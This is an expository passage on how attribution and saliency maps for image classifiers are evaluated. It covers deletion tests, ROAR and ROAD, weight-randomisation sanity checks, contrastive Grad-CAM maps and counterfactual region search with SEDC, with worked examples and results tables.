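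Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues attribute their map's poor deletion score to the metric rather than the map. This explanation favors their own method, but it is plausible because the disadvantage largely disappeared on ordinary photographs.

### How the fill-in affects the score

Like LIME, deletion has to fill in what it removes, and with both methods the probability may fall either because the evidence has gone or because the picture now looks strange. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant value, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained a new network on pictures altered in the same way, it reached 63.53%. The altered pictures evidently still contained most of the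 information needed for classification, but the original network could not use it.

The fill-in can also affect which explanation method scores best. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran deletion on more than 15 attribution methods with a ResNet-50 and over 2,000 ImageNet images. Changing only the fill-in altered the ranking of the methods considerably.

They proved that this happens even for linear models. Occlusion, RISE, integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input all give the best possible order when the fill-in is zero. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad give the best possible order when the fill-in adds random noise to the existing pixels.

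The correct order of pixels by importance depends on how the picture is changed. Suppose the score is 3a + b, where pixel a has the value 1 and pixel b has the value 5. Setting a to zero lowers the score by 3 and setting b to zero lowers it by 5, so b should come first. If each pixel is instead darkened by 1, changing a lowers the score by 3 and changing b lowers it by only 1, so a should come first.

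Insertion rankings were much more stable in these experiments, but Picard and colleagues don't find this reassuring. About 80% of the insertion score built up while the pictures were still very unlike the network's usual inputs, so a method can score well simply by making the picture look normal again in few steps.

They found no fill-in that both removed information thoroughly and kept the picture natural. For most fill-ins, the network confidently predicted some class even when the fill-in covered the whole picture. They propose generating a fill-in for each network, an image that produces no activity in its second-to-last layer. This improves the trade-off but requires access to the network.

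The problem doesn't affect every comparison equally. Elisha and colleagues tried blur, noise and several other alternatives to black in their own tests, and the trends stayed the same.

#### A test on breast scans

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) studied the fill-in on medical images. They trained a vision transformer to classify breast MRI scans as "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant", and explained its predictions for 116 test scans. They then ran deletion with three fill-ins and with attention masking, which removes a patch from the transformer's calculations without painting over it. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM combine attention weights with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradient over each channel.

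| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With the black fill-in, the best method beat a random order by only 0.009, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best methods beat it by 0.176 and HiResCAM by 0.095. The margins were probably smaller with the black fill-in because its value was far below anything in the scans, so the first few patches disrupted the classifier wherever they were.

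Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of the top two methods also depends on the fill-in. The evidence for this is weaker, because the two methods never differ by more than 0.010 and their confidence intervals overlap heavily. The study is also limited to one network and one task, and the classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans. The study shows most clearly that a badly chosen fill-in can make a useful map look no better than chance.

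The two leading methods also produced noticeably different maps for scans without a lesion, despite their similar scores. So a good deletion score isn't enough to identify the correct map.

### Retraining the classifier: ROAR and ROAD

Hooker and colleagues address the fill-in problem with ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. Because the new network is trained on images containing the fill-in, any remaining loss of accuracy should come from missing information. ROAR does this with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed, training five networks at each level.

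The first test used artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features carried information. The features were ranked backwards, with the useless ones at the top, and removed in that order. When the classifier was not retrained, accuracy fell quickly as the useless features were removed, so the worst possible ranking looked good. When it was retrained, accuracy held until all 12 useless features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

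On three photograph collections, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient variant described below) did no better than random rankings. SmoothGrad did worse than the single maps it averages. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. One squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and the other takes their variance.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates a drawback of ROAR with a simple task. A classifier is trained to detect whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map highlights the object, so ROAR paints over it, but the position of the painted patch still shows which side the object was on. The retrained network can use that position to classify the picture, so its accuracy stays high and ROAR wrongly gives the map a bad score.

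They describe the leak with mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the picture after removal and filling:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines how accurate the retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The third cancels the second if the filled picture doesn't reveal where the mask was. If the fill-in is a colour that occurs nowhere else, the network can reconstruct the mask exactly, so the third term is zero and all the information leaked by the mask's shape is counted.

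Rong and colleagues' alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, so that the fill-in is hard to detect. They found that this made the results agree more closely whether the most important or the least important pixels were removed first. It also made retraining unnecessary, which reduces computation by up to 99%.

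*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, first released in 2023 and presented at a 2026 workshop, reports that ROAR and ROAD both tend to favour blurry maps. Removing a smooth blob also removes the neighbouring pixels that a network could use to infer the missing ones, so a blurry map may score well without being more accurate.

ROAR can't check the map for a single misclassified photograph, and the network it retrains is not the one that made the mistake. For someone studying that photograph, ROAR is mainly useful as background evidence about the explanation method. ROAD's fill-in is more practical, because it can be used instead of grey or black for the deleted pixels in an ordinary deletion test of the photograph.

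### Weight randomisation

Weight randomisation checks whether a map depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input. After each step they recomputed the map and compared it with the original, using rank correlation and two measures of visual similarity. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so a map that stays the same can't explain how the trained network recognises images.

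Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, which computes the gradient but discards negative values at each activation step, gave almost the same map throughout. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. The output of these two methods also most resembled the edge detector's.

The outline of a bird was still visible in the integrated gradients map after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But when they kept the signs of the scores, the map's rank correlation with the original fell to about zero almost at once. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found the same drop after randomising only the last layer. The outline survives because integrated gradients multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline,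 so the picture shows up in the map whatever the weights are. A recognisable object in such a map is therefore not evidence that the classifier used it.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained a network on images with randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The network learned nothing that helped it classify new images, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, misleadingly suggesting that the digit explained the network's answer.

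#### Criticism of the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the result of a sanity check depends on the task. In a picture of a single digit on a black background, the digit is the only thing to highlight. A method that works perfectly may therefore produce similar maps for a trained network and a random one.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two further objections. First, a method that produces random noise scores extremely well, because two noise maps have nothing in common. This is partly why noisy gradient maps get better scores. Second, randomising the top layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation.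 In a ResNet-34, connections that skip over layers preserved so much information that the logits before and after randomising one layer were clearly correlated.

They also compared the randomisation test with an occlusion test that replaced patches with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did badly under randomisation but clearly outperformed plain and integrated gradients under occlusion. The two tests therefore can't both be measuring general quality. Occlusion tests have problems of their own, so this result doesn't show that guided backpropagation is a good way to study errors. Randomisation is best used to reject a method whose maps hardly change, not to rank the methods that pass.

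#### Recent use

In 2026, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used the test this way on a brain-tumour network. They randomised only the final classification layer and correlated the maps from before and after. A correlation of 1 means that both maps rank the pixels identically.

| Method | Correlation after randomising the final layer |
|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 1.000 |
| LayerCAM | 0.920 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.683 |
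| XGrad-CAM | 0.487 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.330 |
| HiResCAM | 0.265 |

Eigen-CAM summarises the activity of the feature maps without reference to any class, so it was bound to score 1.000. Of the existing methods tested, LayerCAM most often placed the highest point of its map inside the tumour, yet the map hardly changed when the network could no longer classify tumours. When deeper layers were also randomised, results differed more between random draws than between most of the methods, and the study did not use them to rank the methods more finely.

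Passing the test is less informative for some methods. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) explains a vision transformer's logit as a sum of contributions from parts of an object and pairs of parts. After randomisation, the contributions for photographs of birds and aircraft no longer correlated with the original ones. But the contributions add up to the logit almost exactly, so they could hardly have stayed the same when the logits changed.

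*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomised ten randomly chosen layers, and shuffled the input pixels, to see whether the maps changed. The shuffling test is much weaker. An edge detector would pass it, because shuffling the pixels moves all the edges.

Anyone with the network's weights can run the basic test in a few minutes by copying the network, randomising its last layer and generating a new explanation map for the same photograph. If the new map looks like the original, the original is not evidence about the misclassification.

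### Planted evidence

The tests so far have no correct map to compare with. Researchers can create one by building a task in which they know what the classifier has to use.

Yona and Greenfeld joined pairs of ImageNet photographs side by side. One photograph came from a group of five classes that included "espresso" and "acorn", and the other from a second group that included "baboon" and "payphone". The label was always the class of the photograph from the first group, which could be on either side. When an espresso is paired with a baboon, a network that has learned the task has to use the espresso and ignore the baboon.

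They trained a ResNet-18 on these pairs and compared plain gradients with guided backpropagation. In their examples, both methods highlighted only the relevant photograph when the network was trained, but highlighted both photographs when it was untrained. Guided backpropagation thus passed the kind of test it had failed on ordinary images. They obtained similar results with handwritten digits next to simple shapes, where one network classified the digit and another the shape.

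This is good evidence that guided backpropagation responds to training in some settings, but some doubts about the method remain. The network's accuracy on the photograph pairs was about 77%, so it had not learned the rule perfectly, and the published maps are individual examples, not averages over a test set. Finding the relevant half of a picture is also easier than finding the part of a dog that made a network classify it as a wolf.

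Planted evidence can show that a method misses a cue the classifier certainly uses, but it can't guarantee that the method will find natural cues, which may be fainter or spread over the whole picture. The test is most relevant to an error when the planted cue resembles the suspected cause. If the suspect is a small logo in a corner, one could train a copy of the network on images in which a similar logo determines the label, and check whether the method highlights it. If the method misses the planted logo, its failure to highlight the real one doesn't rule out that the real logo caused the error.

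### Disagreement between methods and between models

Two methods can give different maps of the same photograph without either being wrong, because they measure different things. Occlusion and Shapley values, for example, treat interchangeable patches of snow differently. Before interpreting a disagreement, it is worth checking that each method gives the same result when rerun, since LIME's random sampling alone can change a ranking.

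Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, found that LIME maps differed substantially from occlusion maps even though LIME's surrogate fit fairly well. They combined 60 networks into one predictor and explained it with LIME and with occlusion using squares of three sizes. The surrogate had an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7, but the correlation between the LIME and occlusion maps was only about 0.5 to 0.6. They concluded that LIME was not an adequate substitute for the much slower occlusion method.

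When explanation methods disagree about a region, covering it and running the classifier again is more informative than taking a vote among the methods. A vote is unreliable because methods that fill in covered pixels the same way or rely on the same gradients can share an error.

#### Models that predict equally well

Re Depaolini and Hasson's study mainly compares explanations of different models. They used six pretrained networks to predict how authentic people find AI-generated images. For each network, they kept the pretrained layers fixed and trained a small output module ten times, each time on a different random split of 1,367 images.

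Maps from the ten versions of each network were similar. The average correlation between Grad-CAM maps was 0.99 for four of the networks, 0.85 for EfficientNetB3 and 0.78 for DenseNet161. For LIME it ranged from 0.76 to 0.88. Maps from different networks were much less similar. Grad-CAM maps were at best moderately correlated, and LIME maps were only weakly correlated. Average correlations between occlusion maps were near zero, except for 0.35 between VGG16 and VGG19, which are closely related networks.

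Barlow Twins and DenseNet161 produced different maps even though their predictions correlated almost equally well with human ratings (0.62 and 0.63), so accuracy doesn't account for the difference. The two VGG networks did only somewhat worse (0.54 and 0.56), but they seem to have used different information from the other four networks. Once the researchers controlled for how people rated the images' technical quality, the VGG networks' predictions had almost no remaining connection with authenticity (0.01 and 0.03), compared with 0.15 to 0.24 for the other four.

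"Non-identifiability" in the title means that how well a model predicts doesn't determine which evidence it uses. Some of the figures need caution. The high agreement within each network shows only that the output module was stable, because the pretrained layers never changed. LIME's surrogates for the single networks fitted moderately at best, with an average R² between about 0.44 and 0.60. The networks predicted a rating rather than a class, and the researchers did not run weight randomisation on them.

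Two networks can call the same husky a wolf for different reasons, so their maps may disagree even when each is right about its own network. These results suggest that a Grad-CAM map from a public network could show evidence that the deployed classifier never used, even if the two have similar accuracy. When the deployed classifier is available only through a web service, a method that queries it directly is slower but safer than running Grad-CAM on a substitute.

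When no correct map is known, differences between models can also be used to test an explanation method. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) checks whether the explanations for a set of models with similar performance are consistent with how the models behave. If different models all get the same explanation, the method may be hiding their differences. The paper notes that its results depend on how much it changes the inputs, and it used only 50 test cases.

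### A theoretical limit on attribution

Even a correctly computed map may not answer the question someone wants to ask. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for a large group of methods that includes integrated gradients and Shapley values. The methods in this group are both complete (the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline) and linear (the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations).

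Suppose someone uses such a method to decide whether making a region slightly brighter would raise the score of "wolf". A decision rule can be judged by how often it answers "yes" when the truth is yes and how often it answers "no" when the truth is no. For a coin toss, these two rates add up to 1. By the theorem, for any rule that uses only the attribution scores, there are models for which the rates add up to no more than 1, so in the worst case the map is no better than a coin toss for making this decision.

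An example with a single input shows why. Let b be the brightness of a region, with 0 in the baseline and 1 in the photograph. Network A's score is 0.2 + 0.5b. Network B's score starts at 0.2, rises to 0.9 at b = 0.8, and falls to 0.7 at b = 1. Both scores increase by 0.5 from the baseline to the photograph, so any complete method gives the region an attribution of 0.5 in both networks. Yet making the photograph slightly brighter raises A's score and lowers B's.

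The theorem assumes that the model could be any member of a rich family whose outputs can vary freely between the baseline and the image. Neural networks meet this condition, but linear models don't, because their attribution scores reveal their weights. The theorem also assumes that the user knows nothing about the model apart from the attribution. It is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often trained networks behave like network B.

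The scores still add up to the difference between the classifier's outputs for the baseline and the image, so they remain useful to a user who wants to divide that difference among the regions. The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, which is not complete, and the gradient gives the right answer for a small enough change in brightness. The theorem doesn't cover LIME either, since its coefficients need not add up to that difference, but this doesn't prove that LIME does any better.

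Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question concretely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. In the brightness example, this means making a few slightly brighter copies of the photograph and classifying them. The attribution map is still useful for choosing which region to brighten.

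## Comparing the evidence for the wrong class and the right class

A map for the predicted class shows which regions supported the wrong answer, but it rarely shows why the true class scored lower, because the same regions may have supported the true class almost as strongly. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example with a photograph of a dog and an acoustic guitar. Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21. LIME's explanation for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which they take to be the reason for the error.

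Ribeiro and colleagues are probably right about the fretboard, but acoustic guitars have one too. It explains the error only if it raised the score for "electric guitar" more than the score for "acoustic guitar", and a single map can't show that. They also made maps for the other two classes, but each map shows only regions with positive coefficients, so a reader can see which regions supported both guitars but not which guitar they supported more.

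### Explaining the difference between two logits

The classifier ranks the wrong class w above the true class t if w has the higher logit. The quantity to explain is therefore the lead of one logit over the other:

d(x) = z_w(x) − z_t(x) = ln(p_w / p_t)

The second form follows from the softmax formula and is useful when a service returns only probabilities. For the two guitars, the lead is ln(0.32/0.24), or about 0.29.

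LIME's explanations are linear in the model, so each region's coefficient for d is its coefficient for z_w minus its coefficient for z_t. The numbers in this table are invented, but they give a lead close to the real one.

| Region | "Electric guitar" | "Acoustic guitar" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guitar body | 2.0 | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| Fretboard | 1.5 | 0.9 | +0.6 |
| Dog | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Background | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.1 |
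| Constant | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Full picture | 4.3 | 4.0 | +0.3 |

An explanation for "electric guitar" alone would rank the guitar's body first. But the body supports "acoustic guitar", the right class, even more, so it made the error less likely. "Electric guitar" scored higher because of the fretboard.

According to these surrogates, hiding the fretboard would lower the logits to 2.8 and 3.1, putting the two guitar classes in the right order. But the classifier would then probably answer "Labrador", whose logit would be about 3.9 on this scale, given the real probabilities. The difference between two classes' logits doesn't show how a third class ranks, so it helps to record the other probable classes too.

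The subtraction is exact only if LIME uses the same regions, masks and weights for both classes. K-LASSO can select different regions for each class, which makes the subtraction inexact. Fitting one surrogate directly to d avoids this problem. Shapley values and integrated gradients are also linear in the model, so they can be subtracted in the same way. Finished Grad-CAM maps can't be subtracted this way because Grad-CAM sets their negative values to zero.

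LIME's software normally produces explanations of probabilities, and subtracting these gives a different result. Suppose that hiding the dog eliminates "Labrador" and leaves all other logits unchanged. One guitar's logit still exceeds the other's by 0.29, but their probabilities rise to 0.41 and 0.30, so the gap between the probabilities grows from 0.08 to 0.10. The dog would then seem to affect the choice between the guitars, although it only takes probability from both.

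### Contrastive maps from gradients

Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, build the comparison into Grad-CAM. Their maps answer the question "Why P, rather than Q?", where P is the predicted class and Q is any other class. Ordinary Grad-CAM starts from the gradient of P's logit. The contrastive version starts from the gradient of the training loss that the network would have if Q were the correct label, which is −ln p_Q. For an activity A in the last convolutional layer, this gradient is

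∂(−ln p_Q)/∂A = Σₖ pₖ · ∂zₖ/∂A − ∂z_Q/∂A

If P has nearly all the probability, the sum is close to the gradient of z_P, so the whole expression is close to the gradient of z_P − z_Q. For an uncertain prediction like the guitar, the sum mixes the gradients of several classes, so subtracting the two logits directly gives a cleaner comparison.

In a photograph of a spoonbill, the ordinary map highlighted the bird's body, while the contrast with "flamingo" highlighted the neck, which is longer and more curved in flamingos. When a bull mastiff was contrasted with a boxer, the map highlighted the snout. Contrasts between the mastiff and most of ImageNet's other 999 classes looked the same, because the dog's face distinguishes it from a minibus as well as from a golf ball. The choice of the contrast class Q therefore matters, and when an image is misclassified, the natural choice is the true class.

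Prabhushankar and colleagues show individual examples and don't measure whether the highlighted parts drive the choice. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, measured this for a related method that Wang and Wang proposed in 2022. It starts with the map φ of class t and subtracts the maps of all other classes, weighted by their shares of the remaining probability:

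contrast = φ_t − Σ over s ≠ t of [ p_s / (1 − p_t) ] · φ_s

Most gradient methods produce this result, up to a constant factor, when they explain a class's probability instead of its logit. A map of a probability therefore already contrasts the class with a mixture of the other classes. For "electric guitar", the mixture would be 35% "acoustic guitar", 31% "Labrador" and 34% everything else.

Eriksson and colleagues used a network trained to recognise 200 bird species, and images for which the runner-up, the second most probable class, had a probability above 0.1. They kept only the pixels that a map marked as positive for a class, blurred the rest, and measured the class's share of the top two classes' combined probability. The runner-up's share started at 0.29 and rose to 0.46 with ordinary Grad-CAM and to 0.76 with the contrastive version. Keeping only the pixels marked as negative for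 the runner-up should have lowered its share, but with ordinary Grad-CAM the share rose to 0.40. With the contrastive version it fell to 0.20.

These results matter for diagnosing errors because the true class is often the runner-up, although Eriksson and colleagues don't report results for misclassified images separately. They had less success reproducing the original heatmaps. Their versions had much larger negative areas, probably because they drew the maps differently.

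A similar test works on a single photograph. Elisha and colleagues gradually delete the pixels that a contrastive map ranks highest and record the gap between the two classes' probabilities. If the map accurately identifies the evidence for the wrong class over the true class, the true class should soon become the more probable one. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, a contrastive version of Grad-CAM scored 22.6 on this test and integrated gradients scored 13.5, where higher is better. The usual cautions about how deleted pixels are filled in also apply.

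Another option is to look for evidence against the true class, which ordinary Grad-CAM doesn't show. *Grad-CAM* describes a variant that reverses the sign of the gradient to highlight regions whose removal should raise a class's score. Applied to the true class, it shows regions that may have lowered that class's score. The paper calls these maps "counterfactual explanations", although the method doesn't change the image.

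### When the maps for two classes look alike

Comparing ordinary maps for two classes helps only if the method responds to the choice of class, and some methods hardly do. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018), layer-wise relevance propagation produced almost the same map for "zebra" and "elephant" on a picture containing both animals, highlighting both in each map. A contrastive version highlighted only the zebra for "zebra".

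People also find it hard to tell which class a map explains. In a study for *Grad-CAM*, 43 people saw maps of photographs that each contained two labelled kinds of object, and chose which of the two the map explained. They were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation, compared with 50% for guessing.

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested this on a larger scale. For each image, they took the top 5% of pixels in the maps for the two most probable classes and measured the overlap. They tested whether the median overlap was below half. Grad-CAM failed this test on ResNet-50, VGG-19 and ConvNeXt. It passed on DenseNet-201, but failed there too when they used a different layer. So if the maps for the wrong and the true class coincide, the cause may be the method or the layer rather than the classifier's evidence. They tested only correctly classified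 images, where the second class may be much less probable than the first, so the overlap could differ for misclassified images.

Their own method, also called CASE, takes the gradient for a class and removes the part it shares with the average gradient of the three classes most often confused with it. It passed on all four networks, which is unsurprising because they designed it to make the maps differ. Hiding CASE's top pixels lowered a ResNet-50's confidence by 0.141 on average, compared with 0.136 for Grad-CAM, so the extra separation didn't make the map less faithful by this measure. On VGG-19, however, three other methods did better than CASE. Anyone using CASE on an error should check that the true class is among the three, because otherwise the map will contrast the prediction with other classes.

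### Patterns of error

Most errors fit one of five patterns when we look at a map for each class and a contrast between the two. Each pattern suggests a cause, which still needs testing.

| What the maps show | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The two classes' maps cover different objects | The picture contains both objects | Is the wrong answer also a correct label? |
| The wrong class's map covers one part of the true object | A detail that resembles the wrong class | Hide that part |
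| The wrong class's map covers the surroundings | A shortcut | Change the background |
| Both maps cover the same region | Similar classes, or a method that ignores the class | Make a contrastive map |
| The maps have no readable pattern | A poor explanation, or a cue spread over the picture | Check R², then try another method |

Carleton College's *LIME with the Cats and Dogs Dataset* gives a clear example of the first pattern. A ResNet classified a photograph of a pug as "tennis ball" with a probability of 0.59, and LIME highlighted a corner of the picture that contained a tennis ball. *Grad-CAM* describes a similar error, in which the network VGG-16 classified a picture labelled "volcano" as "sandbar". The map for "sandbar" covered the foreground, while the map for "volcano" located the volcano. The network had found evidence for both classes, so more training pictures of volcanoes might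 not help.

An Abyssinian cat that the ResNet classified as a "horned viper" fits the second pattern. LIME highlighted the tail, which is shaped like a snake. According to Carleton College, LIME could not explain why the network relied on the tail instead of the parts that look like a cat. The evidence for "horned viper" can't be compared with the evidence for the true class, because ImageNet has no class for Abyssinian cats, only for a few others such as tabby and Siamese. The evidence for a cat may therefore have been split among several classes. Together, these could have had a higher probability than "horned viper", which had only 0.21. In such a case it makes sense to add up the probabilities of all the cat classes and explain ln(p_viper / p_cats). Elisha and colleagues recommend asking questions about groups of classes for similar reasons.

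Eriksson and colleagues found a possible case of the background pattern in one of their bird photographs. The contrastive map for the most probable species concentrated on a few spots away from the bird. They suggest that the network may have used the background, but they didn't cover those spots to test this.

Carleton College also describes a map that is hard to read. The ResNet classified a Birman cat sitting in a carton as "carton", with a probability of 0.64. That answer is reasonable, but LIME highlighted the cat, along with scattered pieces of boxes behind it. It is unclear from the picture alone whether the fault lies with LIME or with the network.

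A readable pattern can also mislead. *Grad-CAM* describes a prediction of "syringes" that seemed inexplicable until the map for that class made it look reasonable. But someone who already knows that the model predicted "horned viper" will easily see a snake in a cat's tail. The resemblance makes the explanation plausible, but the explanation may not reflect how the model made its prediction.

### Errors between similar tree species

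In *BarkNet-Lite*, Ali, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) reported a set of errors in which the maps for the wrong class and the right class covered the same region. They trained a small network to recognise 20 tree species in Bangladesh from smartphone photographs of bark. The network misclassified 88 of 2,149 test images, including ten photographs of lychee bark that it classified as mast tree. Both species develop smooth, dark grey-brown bark, which can lack distinguishing features in a close-up.

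Across the 88 errors, the network gave the wrong class an average probability of 0.55 and the true class 0.20. In 22 of them, it gave the true class more than 0.30. Grad-CAM maps for the two classes highlighted the same patch of bark. Ali and colleagues conclude that these are failures "of discrimination, not attention", meaning that the network used the right part of the picture but assigned it to the wrong species.

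The probabilities support this conclusion better than the maps do. The true species was the second choice in about 64 of the 88 errors, so the network usually had some evidence for it. The maps would probably have highlighted bark in any case, since the trunk is the main subject of these photographs. Ali and colleagues also report no measure of the overlap, and Grad-CAM often produces similar maps for different classes. A contrastive map would have better tested whether some part of the patch favoured the wrong species.

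Ali and colleagues checked their maps in two other ways. Randomising the network's last layers made the maps nearly uniform, and the original maps had a deletion score of 0.298, compared with 0.342 for random maps. The maps therefore depend on what the network learned, but they aren't very precise. Each map has a 7×7 grid, which is too coarse to show individual cracks in the bark.

The researchers suggest that higher-resolution images would fix the errors, but they didn't test this. The errors may also not be typical of practical use, because each tree contributed 10 to 40 photographs, and photographs of the same tree appear in both the training and test sets. The network may make more errors, and different kinds of errors, on trees it has never seen.

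### The region and the feature

Even a perfect map of the lychee errors would not show which visual features led to them, because a map has only one number for each place, and a patch of bark has a colour, a texture and a pattern of cracks all in the same place.

The class activation map loses this information when it adds the weighted channels in each cell. Suppose one channel responds to smoothness and another to dark colour. The numbers are again invented.

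| Channel | Activity | Weight for "mast tree" | Weight for "lychee" | Contribution to the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| Dark colour | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

The cell's value is 4.0 in the map for "mast tree" and 3.5 in the map for "lychee", so both maps highlight it. The contrastive map gives it +0.5, which correctly indicates that the patch favours the wrong class. But none of the three maps shows that smoothness caused the error while colour counted against the error.

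Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, try to recover the missing information by showing example pictures instead of a heatmap. For each of two classes, they collect up to 60 images that the network assigns to that class and record the network's internal activity at the places that mattered most. They then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activity. The method groups the activity on one side of the classifier into six recurring patterns, or concepts, and illustrates each with the image crops that match it best.

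They applied this to Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes. When they explained each breed separately, both sets of crops showed similar noses, eyes and ears. When they contrasted the breeds, three of the six concepts for "malamute" showed paws on grass, plain grass and the tops of human heads. To test the effect of human heads, they pasted a person into 60 images that the network had classified as huskies. The average probability of "husky" fell from 0.377 to 0.265, and that of "malamute" rose from 0.203 to 0.265. A black patch of the same shape lowered both slightly, to 0.342 and 0.189, so covering part of the picture doesn't explain the rise in "malamute".

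This is good evidence that the network associates people with malamutes, though the pasted person came from a picture that it had already classified as a malamute. The method also works better on some networks than others. Herdt and Otero Baguer shifted the internal activity along the direction that separated two classes, which should change the answer from one to the other. This shift worked for about 80% of class pairs in the network used for the dogs, which was trained to resist adversarial examples, but for only 34% in a standard ResNet-50. The concepts describe two classes across many images, so someone with a single misclassified husky still has to check whether grass or a person appears in that photograph.

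*Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) starts from one image instead. For a picture of a teapot, it finds the vase picture that the network represents most similarly and lists the channels that were relevant to only one of the two. The explanation consists of the concepts the teapot picture contains and those it lacks. Even when the method used only the most relevant channels, which together accounted for a quarter of total relevance, the median list had about 17 entries. Someone still has to work out what each channel responds to before the list can explain an error.

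## Changing the image to test an explanation

An attribution map gives only a hypothesis about an error, for example that a classifier labeled an image "wolf" because of the snow. Changing the image tests the hypothesis. If the snow caused the error, removing it should change the label, but removing an equally large area of something else should not. LIME's surrogate also predicts the new probability, which can be checked against the classifier's output.

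A counterfactual explanation is a visible, meaningful change to the image that changes the predicted class. People make such changes by hiding regions, pasting in parts of another photograph, or generating a new version of the picture.

### Removing regions

Vermeire and Martens (2020), in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, introduced SEDC, which searches for a small set of regions whose removal changes the predicted class. Suppose a classifier C assigns the image I to class c. An explanation E then has to meet three conditions:

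- E ⊆ I (E consists of regions of the image)
- C(I ∖ E) ≠ c (removing E changes the class)
- C(I ∖ E′) = c for every smaller set E′ ⊂ E (removing only part of E does not)

A set that meets the last condition is irreducible. Like LIME, SEDC needs only the classifier's scores, and it works as follows:

1. Hide each region alone and run the classifier. If this changes the class, stop.
2. Otherwise, take the set of regions that lowered the score of the predicted class most, and try hiding each remaining region along with it.
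3. If the class still doesn't change, add the new sets to the list of candidates, delete the set just expanded, and repeat step 2 with the best candidate on the list.

This is called a best-first search because it always expands the most promising set, even if that means going back to a smaller one. If several sets change the class in the same round, SEDC returns the one that lowers the score most.

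In the earlier three-region husky example, the classifier has only two classes, so it answers "wolf" whenever the probability is above 0.5.

| Hidden region | Probability of "wolf" | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.9 | wolf |
| snow | 0.2 | husky |
| head | 0.7 | wolf |
| tree | 0.9 | wolf |

SEDC stops after the first round and returns the snow. Hiding the head and the tree together still leaves 0.7, so the snow is the only irreducible set.

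The search takes longer with real photographs. Vermeire and Martens divided a picture of a chihuahua into 37 regions, and hiding two of them near the nose changed the classifier's answer to "French bulldog". Finding two regions takes at least 37 + 36 = 73 runs of the classifier, and finding five would take at least 175.

The search doesn't guarantee an irreducible set when the classifier is non-linear. Suppose that the probability of "wolf" is 0.1, plus 0.8 if either of two patches of snow is visible, plus 0.05 if a tree is visible. Hiding only one patch doesn't change the probability, so SEDC starts with the tree, then adds one patch and then the other. It returns all three regions, although hiding the two patches would have been enough. Checking every subset of the result would reveal the smaller set. When Vermeire and Martens did this for 100 pictures of cats, they found a smaller set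 for only two. The check took too long for two others, because a set of 23 regions has more than eight million subsets.

They also compared SEDC with LIME and SHAP on 100 cat pictures, running each method ten times per picture. LIME and SHAP used 1,000 samples and had to return as many regions as SEDC did.

| | SEDC | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions shared by all ten runs | 100% | 68% | 60% |
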